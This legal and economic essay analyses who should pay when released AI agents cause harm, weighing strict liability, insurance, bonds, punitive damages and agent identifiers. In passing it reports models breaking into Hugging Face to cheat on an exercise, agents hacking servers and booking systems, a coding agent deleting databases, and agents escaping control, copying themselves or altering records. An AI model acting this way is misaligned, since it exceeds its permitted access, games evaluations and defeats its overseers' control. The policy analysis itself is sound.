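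Whether the doctrine applies to the releaser in the test case depends on how a court describes the activity. If the court describes it as "running an AI agent", the claim probably fails, because millions of people do that and reasonable care makes most agents fairly safe. The claim is stronger if the court describes it as "running an agent that nobody can stop", because few people do that and nobody can take further care once the agent is running. A judge might reply that the obvious precaution is not to release the agent, so negligence law already covers the case.

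This form of strict liability also covers only physical harm, which includes property damage. The company might therefore not recover its $30,000 even if a court agreed that the release was abnormally dangerous.

### Wild animals and stray dogs

Weil also compares frontier AI companies to keepers of wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. A dog's owner is usually liable without fault only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous, although many states have stricter laws on dog bites.

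The difference matters because most agents are more like dogs than tigers. If courts applied the rule for dogs, a releaser would have to pay without proof of carelessness only if they knew that the particular agent was dangerous, for example from a report that earlier copies had broken into servers. Under the rule for wild animals, they would have to pay even if every earlier copy had behaved well.

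According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center extend the comparison by sorting AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can answer for them. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian and a system that steers cars to a pit bull. They compare low-risk systems without an owner to foxes, which medieval England largely tolerated, and dangerous systems that no one controls to wolves, which it exterminated.

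Unlike a wild wolf, an uncontrolled AI agent was started by somebody. A person who releases an agent should not escape responsibility for the damage it does by giving up control of it, just as a person who abandons a pit bull in the woods should not escape responsibility for the dog. Animal law has not always been so strict. Under an old exception, a keeper is not liable for a wild animal that has returned to its natural state in a place where its kind already lives. Courts should not extend that exception to someone who releases an agent and argues that the internet is already full of them.

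### The agent as an employee

Under the rule of respondeat superior, employers must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised them carefully. Weil writes that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. The rule does not apply to OpenAI's models because they are not employees or legal persons with duties of their own.

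It is hard to hold an agent's owner liable in the way an employer is because, as LawAI points out, an employer is liable only for an employee's tort, or civil wrong. If an agent cannot commit a tort, its owner is not liable under this rule. A legislature could change this by giving agents legal duties. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would rather let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the agent a legal person. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists the factors Gervais and Nay want courts to consider, including how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal.

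Weil uses the example of a nightclub bouncer to illustrate the limits of an employer's liability. The club must pay if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the top score OpenAI had asked for, so they were still doing their job, though by unlawful means. The company would probably not be liable under this rule if a model instead pursued a goal it had acquired by accident in training.

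By the same reasoning, the releaser in the test case would have to pay, because the agent stole computing power to keep running, as instructed. If the agent had instead attacked a newspaper's website for reasons nobody could explain, the releaser might escape liability, even though that behaviour would be more alarming.

An employer's liability also usually depends on having the right to control how the work is done. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, generally does not have to pay for harm the plumber carelessly causes. A releaser could argue that an agent beyond their control is more like a contractor than an employee. A court could answer that the releaser gave up control on purpose, and that the contractor rule has exceptions for especially dangerous work.

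### Judging the person who uses the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest holding the people who use AI programs to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention might let the people who use them escape liability.

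One view is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. If a company would be liable when its human buyer signed a bad contract, it should be liable when its software does the same. On the same view, people should also be liable for carelessness in training, supervising or hosting an AI program.

Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and require reasonable care from whoever uses it. This would change little for ordinary negligence in the test case, because negligence is already an objective standard. It would matter more for claims that require intention. If courts applied the presumption to trespass to chattels, the company could recover its clean-up costs without showing that the releaser had meant to interfere with its website.

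The law often requires proof of what a person actually thought to protect that person's freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required such proof in prosecutions for threats so that fear of punishment would not discourage lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin correctly answer that an AI program has no liberty to protect. But the defendant is still a person, so their answer is more convincing for a $30,000 compensation claim than for a prison sentence.

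Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also doubts that AI needs a new branch of law. He analyses liability economically, asking which rules would benefit society most, and finds that AI agents mostly resemble ordinary products. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment, and he thinks they could handle opaque AI systems similarly. He also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

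Herbosch sees a stronger case for changing the law when a system is very complex or when much of its benefit goes to people other than its developer or user. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system saves society $10 million a year but earns its developer only $1 million. If the developer had to pay for $2 million of mistakes, it might withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. This argument doesn't apply to the releaser in the test case, because most of the benefit goes to the releaser or stays in the agent's wallet.

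### Alice's fitness class

IMDA tests fault-based and strict liability on a hypothetical case. Alice uses an agent from Company Y as a personal assistant and has told it to ask before doing anything sensitive. She keeps her card details in a document stored with Z, a cloud provider. When she asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get her card details. The hack costs Z money and exposes other customers' documents, which thieves use to steal those customers' identities.

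Three months after the paper appeared, Axios reported a case similar to this example. An Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

The table compares how Z's claim would proceed under the two systems.

| Step | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Harm was foreseeable, but Y may have been too remote from Z to owe it a duty | Z need not prove one |
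| Breach | The court compares each defendant's precautions with what that defendant could control | Z need not prove one |
| Causation | Z must separate the effects of the model, Y's software and Alice's instructions | Z proves that the agent caused the loss, and the defendants divide the bill later |
| Foreseeability | Hacking may be too great a departure from booking a class | Depends on how the legislature limits liability |
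| Everyone was careful | Z bears its own loss | At least one defendant pays |

Alice would have a good defence to a negligence claim. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent would normally have consulted her, but she was asleep and the class might soon fill up. So a better instruction might have made no difference, though such records do not always show why a model acted. The group was also unsure how closely an ordinary user should have to watch an agent designed to act on its own.

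Participants in the discussion disagreed about strict liability, partly because it would be hard to decide who should pay first. One option was to let the victim claim against any of several companies, which would then share the cost according to how much control each had. Another was to make the richest company, or the one closest to the victim, pay first and recover money from the others.

The releaser in the test case is easier to hold liable. They chose the model, assembled the software, gave it a goal and removed the means of stopping it, so the company does not have to work out which of several businesses made the mistake. They also did the opposite of Alice, who told her agent to ask permission. Singapore's courts might be more receptive to the company's claim than American courts, because Singapore uses the same basic test for a duty of care whether the loss is physical or financial.

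### Which rules would reach an individual?

Most proposals for AI liability target companies. For example, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. The table compares AB 316 with the *AI LEAD Act* (a U.S. Senate bill), a model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), and the European Union's Product Liability Directive.

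| Rule | Who may have to pay | What the victim must prove | The releaser in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (in force) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | An existing claim, such as negligence | Covered, and cannot blame the agent's autonomy |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers, and some people who use AI | Usually carelessness or a dangerous defect | Probably covered |
| Future of Life Institute's bill (model law) | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused a catastrophe | Exempt |
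| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers | A defect that caused injury or certain other damage | Usually not covered |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The bill mainly targets developers, but it also covers "deployers", which it defines as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes. A deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed.

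The definition of "developer" is also broad enough to include a person who designs or codes an AI system for personal use. Someone who released an agent might therefore be liable for failing to design it with reasonable care if they wrote the software that turned the model into an agent. The bill also covers financial injury and lets successful claimants recover their lawyers' fees, which would remove two of the small company's problems. But the section on who can sue mentions individuals and attorneys general, not companies, even though "claimant" includes companies elsewhere in the bill. Congress would need to clarify this if it wants businesses to be able to sue.

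The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wrote its model bill for much larger disasters. A developer would be strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. It exempts end users and deployers, even those who deliberately release an agent, from its new liability, but victims could still sue them for negligence.

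The EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data caused by a defective product. The directive excludes claims by companies and claims for pure economic loss, so it would not help the small company. A releaser who builds an agent for commercial use might count as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist probably would not.

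The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. For people using AI privately, that presumption would have applied mainly if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, which might include removing an agent's off switch.

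In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee agreement on it. Business groups had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act were enough, and the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden. A European who wants to sue a careless releaser therefore still has to rely on national negligence law.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay written after the attack on Hugging Face, proposes making anyone who deploys an AI model, including an individual releaser, directly liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. When a claim depends on intention, courts would look at the AI's apparent intention. They would then treat the releaser in the test case like a person who had used the stolen password. They would treat Alice the same way, which is a good reason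 to limit the rule to people who knowingly give up control.

### The arguments against strict liability

Businesses might stop offering useful agents if they had to pay for every unpredictable loss. Members of IMDA's group worried that damage from an agent could spread much further than damage from a defective kettle. They suggested capping liability, or limiting it to high-risk uses or to victims one or two steps removed from the agent. A rule limited to knowing release would be even narrower, and would not cover a business that keeps a working off switch.

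Some of the group also objected that strict liability treats careful and careless developers alike. Both are liable after an accident, but careful developers should have fewer accidents. In an invented example, a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. Their expected liabilities are $10,000 and $50,000, so the careless developer would save money by taking the same precautions if they cost less than $40,000. Others in the group replied that even a careful developer chooses to sell an agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

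Users might also become careless if somebody else always paid. Alice might stop telling her agent to ask permission if Company Y had to cover any damage. This is a good reason not to place all the liability on developers, but it does not excuse someone who knowingly releases an agent, because they would be paying for their own decision.

A more practical objection is that strict liability would add little in the test case, where carelessness is already easy to prove. It would matter more when someone took a precaution that failed. For example, a student might give up the password but program the agent to stop after a week, and the agent might find a way to keep running. If a jury decided that the student had been reasonably careful, the victim would receive nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability the student would have to pay, which may seem harsh but puts the loss on the person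 who chose to run the experiment rather than on the victim.

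## Does liability deter people who could never pay?

Liability does little to deter people from risking damage far greater than they could pay for. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 after an accident. That person treats the debt as if it were only $30,000, because either amount would take everything they own. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, even if they could pay part of what they owe.

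### A precaution that costs $50,000

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent in the test case has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million in damage. For $50,000, the releaser could hire a security firm to watch the agent and stop it if it attacked anything, which would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. The expected damage to society would fall by $900,000, from $1 million to $100,000.

The releaser has only $200,000 to lose. Without the precaution, their expected loss is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000. With it, the expected loss is 0.001 × $200,000 = $200. They would be spending $50,000 to save $1,800, so they don't hire the firm.

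Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts this in general terms. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the person's assets. Society is best off when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible, but a person who is strictly liable minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. Once the harm exceeds the person's assets, making it larger has no effect on the sum. The releaser would take no more care to avoid $100 billion in damage than to avoid $200,000.

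This calculation already assumes strict liability, so adopting strict liability would not change the result. Negligence law gives a slightly stronger incentive because a person who takes reasonable care owes nothing. The precaution would save the releaser the full $2,000, which is still far less than it costs. The releaser would need at least $5 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself under negligence law, and about $5.6 million under strict liability.

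*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money rather than effort. The type of cost matters partly because a court cannot take money already spent on a precaution. In this example, that makes the precaution only $50 more attractive.

The releaser also has too little reason to abandon the project. They expect to gain $15,000 and lose $2,000, so they go ahead, even though the agent exposes other people to $1 million in expected damage. Even with the precaution, the project would cost society $150,000 to earn $15,000, so the best outcome is that nobody releases the agent.

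### Bankruptcy and disasters that close the courts

The releaser may have less than $200,000 at stake, because American states let debtors keep some property, often including part of the value of a home. If the law protected $100,000 of the releaser's assets, the precaution would save them only $900.

A court could take part of the releaser's wages for years, but bankruptcy can cancel many debts. It does not cancel debts for "willful and malicious injury", which the Supreme Court limited to intended injuries in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998). Someone who wanted the damage would therefore still owe the debt. The releaser in the test case did not intend any damage, so they could probably cancel the debt and keep their future earnings.

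Human extinction, or any disaster that stops the legal system working, would also prevent victims from suing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI companies, calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He also applies the term to damage so large that it would bankrupt the defendant and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

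### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require people to buy liability insurance before they run an AI agent, as most American states require of car owners. The releaser would then pay for the expected damage in advance, through the premium. Before the insurer's costs and profit, full coverage would cost $1 million without the precaution and $100,000 with it.

| Rule | What the $50,000 precaution saves the releaser |
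|---|---|
| Strict liability without insurance | $1,800 |
| Insurance and assets must total $10 million, and the premium reflects care | $90,000 |
| Full cover, and the premium reflects care | $900,000 |
| Full cover, and everyone pays the same premium | Nothing |

If the premium depended on how much care the buyer took, anyone who had to buy full cover would take the precaution. In the test case, the premium and the security firm would together cost the releaser $150,000. The project would earn them $15,000, so they would drop it.

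The requirement would also stop some worthwhile projects. A researcher with $60,000 might want to run an agent whose results would be worth $500,000. The project is worth more than it costs, but she can't pay the $150,000 cost in advance. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement may be lower than the full harm.

The insurer has to know what precautions its customers take. If it charges everyone the same, fully insured customers have no financial reason to be careful and may take less care than uninsured people, who risk their savings. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), insurers need to link likely losses to an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and its customers' exposure. Incident data are scarce. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also warns that misbehaving agents may try to alter their own records.

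An insurer could check before the release that the releaser had hired a security firm. It would find an agent nobody was watching much harder to price, and would probably refuse to cover one without a working off switch. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on knowingly releasing uncontrolled agents, at least for people who obeyed the insurance requirement.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Drillers are also easier to regulate than people who release AI agents, because a well stays in one place and an inspector can find out who owns it.

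A person acting in secret would not buy the insurance. Customers might refuse to deal with uninsured agents, but *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains why similar pressure would not get every agent onto a proposed register. Some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and a stranger harmed by an agent never chose to deal with it. Trout says that people cannot buy insurance for intentional attacks or misuse, and he writes that "insurers will never replace the police." The insurance mandate he favours would cover a few major AI developers.

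### What insurers covered in 2026

Compulsory insurance would work only if insurers were willing to sell it, and in 2026 many American insurers were trying to cover less AI risk. Ordinary policies had often covered AI losses because nothing excluded them, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent.

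In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and form CG 35 08 applies to liability for products and completed work.

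Some insurers have written broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an exclusion from the insurer Berkley for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. If the small company in the test case had a policy with this wording and its customers sued it over the break-in, the insurer might refuse to pay because a stranger had used AI.

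Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file with regulators. According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Still, Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

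According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, leading cyber insurers, by contrast, expressly cover security failures caused by AI, although a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Insurers usually write these policies with an intruder in mind. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company, using valid credentials, so a policy of this kind might not have covered the loss.

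The small company in the test case is in a better position because the agent was an intruder with a stolen password. The company's own cyber policy, if it had one, might pay the $30,000. This would compensate the company but would not deter the releaser, who pays nothing unless the insurer finds and sues them.

A few insurance products are designed for AI risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions AI liability insurance from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February. But the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies.

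Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model. Agents that different people build on the same open-weight model could create this problem.

### Bonds posted before release

A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a person puts up in advance and loses if they cause damage. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares collateral for AI agents to the performance bonds that building contractors post. Xu proposes that agents eventually put up their own cryptocurrency as security.

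A cash bond prevents the releaser from hiding or spending the money before a court can take it. But a releaser who posts all of their $200,000 still has only $200,000 at stake, and the precaution still saves them $1,800. To make the precaution worthwhile, the bond would have to be about $5.6 million, which they could not afford. A large cash bond therefore deters people with few assets by excluding them, not by making them more careful. It would also exclude some careful people, including many who could afford a $100,000 premium.

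One advantage of a bond is that nobody has to monitor the releaser's precautions. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement, which works much like a cash bond, can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful people are. The authorities would have to estimate the possible damage to set the amount of the bond, and prove which agent caused a loss.

They should also keep the bond until the owner shows that the agent has stopped, because the damage might come long after the release. This would give owners a good reason to keep an off switch. But a person who wanted to stay anonymous would not post a bond.

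### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are an award on top of compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to make defendants pay for the risk of disasters that courts could never compensate. Courts would award them after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 100 + 8,000 = 8,100, even if the only accident that happens is a minor one. Weil would divide the cost of this risk among the accidents that reach court.

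Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $10 million. It also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small break-in that reveals the same danger. The punitive damages for the break-in would have to be $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million.

The releaser couldn't pay $100 million in punitive damages either, but the threat might still deter them because a small break-in is much more likely than a disaster. If they owed only $30,000 in compensation for the break-in, the expected cost would be 0.10 × $30,000 = $3,000. With punitive damages they would lose everything they own, or $200,000, so the expected cost would be 0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000, which is more than their $15,000 gain. This assumes that the victim always finds the releaser and wins. If that happened only 40 per cent of the time, the expected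 cost would be $8,000 and they would release the agent.

American courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the releaser in the test case may well have been reckless. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. That limit would be a serious obstacle to Weil's plan for large companies, but with compensation of $30,000, a ratio of nine would allow $270,000 in punitive damages, which is enough to ruin the releaser.

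A jury would have to estimate how likely the defendant should have thought a disaster was. Weil expects experts to disagree about this, but thinks rough estimates are good enough if juries do not consistently err in one direction. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion, he accepts that companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore set higher punitive damages where preventing the small accident would also have made a disaster less likely.

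Unlike insurance, punitive damages do not require the releaser to do anything in advance. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil now combines punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Someone who secretly released an agent could ignore the insurance requirement but would still face the damages if identified.

### Robin Hanson's foom liability

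"Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but in *Foom Liability* he proposes a rule that he thinks would be useful whether the risk is high or low. He would combine strict liability and compulsory insurance with damages of

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

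where H is the victims' loss, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. N is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
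- It stole other people's property.

The agent in the test case arguably meets four of these conditions: it acted as an agent, could do many tasks, had no monitoring and stole computing power. If M is $10,000 and F is 2, the releaser owes ($10,000 + $30,000) × 2⁴ = $640,000. The amount owed would double if the agent had also fought its owner for control, but this releaser gave up control voluntarily. If Hanson's rule were applied to knowing release, it should treat giving up control as at least as serious as losing it.

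Courts would find this formula easier to apply than Weil's because they would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. They would still need reliable records to decide whether an agent had deceived anyone or changed its values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI may kill everyone, said he could see the rule helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

Liability of $640,000 deters an uninsured releaser who has $200,000 no more than liability of $200,000 does. A reply, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. No insurer would sell such a policy to a person with $200,000. Applying the requirement to individuals would therefore effectively ban them from running the agents it covered, but a person acting in secret would ignore it.

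### Prison when money is not enough

Prison can deter people who have little money to lose. Shavell recommends considering criminal penalties for people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at stake, though he notes that punishment is expensive for society.

A penalty that applied only after a disaster would have to be extremely severe. The precaution reduces the chance of disaster by 0.9 percentage points, which saves the releaser $1,800 in expected damages. For the threat of prison to make up the remaining $48,200 of the precaution's cost, the releaser would have to fear prison as much as losing about $5.4 million ($48,200 ÷ 0.009), even if conviction were certain after a disaster.

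If the release itself were a crime, a much lighter sentence could be enough to deter it. The releaser expects to gain $13,000 after allowing for damages. If they think they have a 5 per cent chance of being convicted, a sentence they fear as much as losing $260,000 would cancel that gain.

Prosecutors would have to prove what the releaser knew, but they would not need an insurer to monitor precautions or a jury to estimate the cost of a disaster. Prosecution would not depend on the releaser having registered or bought anything, so a secret release could still lead to prison. But if secrecy reduced the chance of conviction to 1 per cent, the sentence would deter the releaser only if they feared it at least as much as losing $1.3 million.

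## Can agents be traced to the people who released them?

A heavy sentence does little to deter someone who can't be traced. Tracing could be easier with agent identifiers, which are verifiable credentials that link a running agent to a responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Several companies now issue them, but someone who plans to abandon an agent has little reason to get one.

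### How an agent identifier works

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model need different IDs because an attacker may have hijacked one while the other works normally. Each ID would contain a unique string of characters and information about the instance, such as the company running it, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents it created or that created it.

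South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain how to connect an agent to a person. They adapt the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Dana wants an agent to spend up to $200 on train tickets:

1. Dana logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for people online. It issues a signed digital record, or token, with information about her.
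2. She registers the agent with the provider, and a second token records the agent's identifier and details. The company that supplies the agent could do this for her automatically.
3. She signs a third token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when its permission expires.
4. The agent shows the tokens to the ticket website. The website checks the signatures, confirms with the provider that the tokens are valid, and makes sure that the purchase is within the $200 limit.

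If the agent floods the website with fake bookings, the website's operator can block it and report its identifier to the provider, which knows who registered the agent. The police might need a warrant to get Dana's name from the provider.

This works only if the provider knows who Dana really is. South and colleagues would allow a link to an ordinary e-mail account as well as to a stronger form of digital identity. If someone opened the e-mail account under a false name, the agent may not be traceable beyond that account.

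Someone could also attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Chan and colleagues suggest using digital signatures and tying each ID to the agent's outputs, but they accept that people could still lend or misuse IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that someone could steal them. An ID should not be the only evidence against anyone, because the person it names may be innocent.

### Tracing a scam caller

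Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several more agents, perhaps on different companies' systems, and each one makes calls. The telephone company records the calling agent's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from those IDs to the original agent and then to its user.

The police could also ask internet providers to trace the agents' IP addresses, so Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in this case. But saving time can strengthen deterrence. In the first section's example, a four-year delay cut a $20,000 expected penalty to about $13,700, less than the releaser's $15,000 gain. If IDs brought the penalty forward to one year after the release, it would be worth about $18,200, enough to deter the releaser.

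### What companies have deployed

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems already available, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which helps organisations manage their agents' identities, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which gives agents a standard way to communicate. Blycha and colleagues argue that such systems can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

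According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), companies that provide agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. A bank that can read one company's identifiers might not be able to read another's.

Tracing becomes harder when agents delegate work. Dana's agent might ask a travel agent's AI to find a ticket, and that AI might ask a third to buy it. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard ready for general use lets every service in such a chain trace the permission back to the human who gave it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes having services check the whole chain and preventing agents from passing on more authority than they have, so the third agent could spend no more than Dana's $200.

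These systems mostly help people who want to keep control of their agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to issue IDs to agents that people run themselves, as the releaser in the test case does.

### Counting agents that copy themselves

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, begins with a story set in 2030, in which a person lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

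It is hard to say how many agents were involved. The 17 copies might count as one agent if they work towards the same goal, or as 17 if each has its own task. An agent may also change gradually as its owner updates its model and instructions, and a copy may inherit only some of the original's memories.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to a responsible human. Thick identity distinguishes agents by their goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agent itself. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Similarly, taking money from one copy of an agent may have no effect on another copy with different goals.

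Deterring a person from releasing an agent requires little information about the agent's identity. If the agent in the test case made 40 copies of itself, the small company would need to know who started the original, but not whether the copies were one agent or 40. Links between the copies' IDs could show who started it, but Chan and colleagues note that a user can break such a link by manually copying an instance's inputs into a new one. An agent that sets up its own copies could probably do the same.

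### Giving an agent property that a court can take

Knowing who released an agent may not help if that person has died, lives abroad or has no money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a kind of company that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would record its owners.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The agent in charge could use the key to give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission against the registry before accepting a payment. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's own act, so it could not avoid liability by blaming an agent.

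Suppose the agent in the test case ran through an A-corp and had earned $40,000. The small company could sue the A-corp and collect its $30,000 even if the releaser had disappeared. The threat of losing money might also lead a capable agent to avoid lawsuits, because almost any long-term goal requires computing power, which costs money.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib built an online simulation to show that language models change their behaviour when the legal consequences change. This is limited evidence, because responding to a penalty in a simulation is easier than anticipating a real lawsuit months later. An agent with only $500 would also be judgment-proof, like a person with no savings, because it could not pay substantial damages.

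The agent might also keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the wallet's keys controls the money, and that the underlying system gives nobody a way to disable the wallet. A court that knew about the wallet might still be unable to seize the money.

Another objection is that an A-corp could give resources to an agent that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to cause serious harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that a court can confiscate an A-corp's property more easily than hidden property. This is a reasonable argument for registering agents that would own property anyway, but a weaker one for encouraging more agents to own property.

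### Would an A-corp shield its owner?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give A-corp owners limited liability, so an owner would normally risk losing only what they had invested. This could remove much of the threat to a releaser. In the first section, a 10 per cent chance of losing $200,000 was enough to deter the releaser. If they put the agent in an A-corp with $2,000 and risked only that, their expected loss would fall from $20,000 to $200.

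One argument for limited liability is that it would encourage people to register their agents. Another is that making owners pay for harm they could not practically have prevented would not deter anyone. The second argument does not apply to knowing release, because the releaser could have kept the off switch or never started the agent.

Existing law would still provide some protection. Courts can make a company's owners pay its debts if the owners gave it too little money for its business, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. People also remain liable for their own negligence and crimes, so the small company could still sue the releaser directly.

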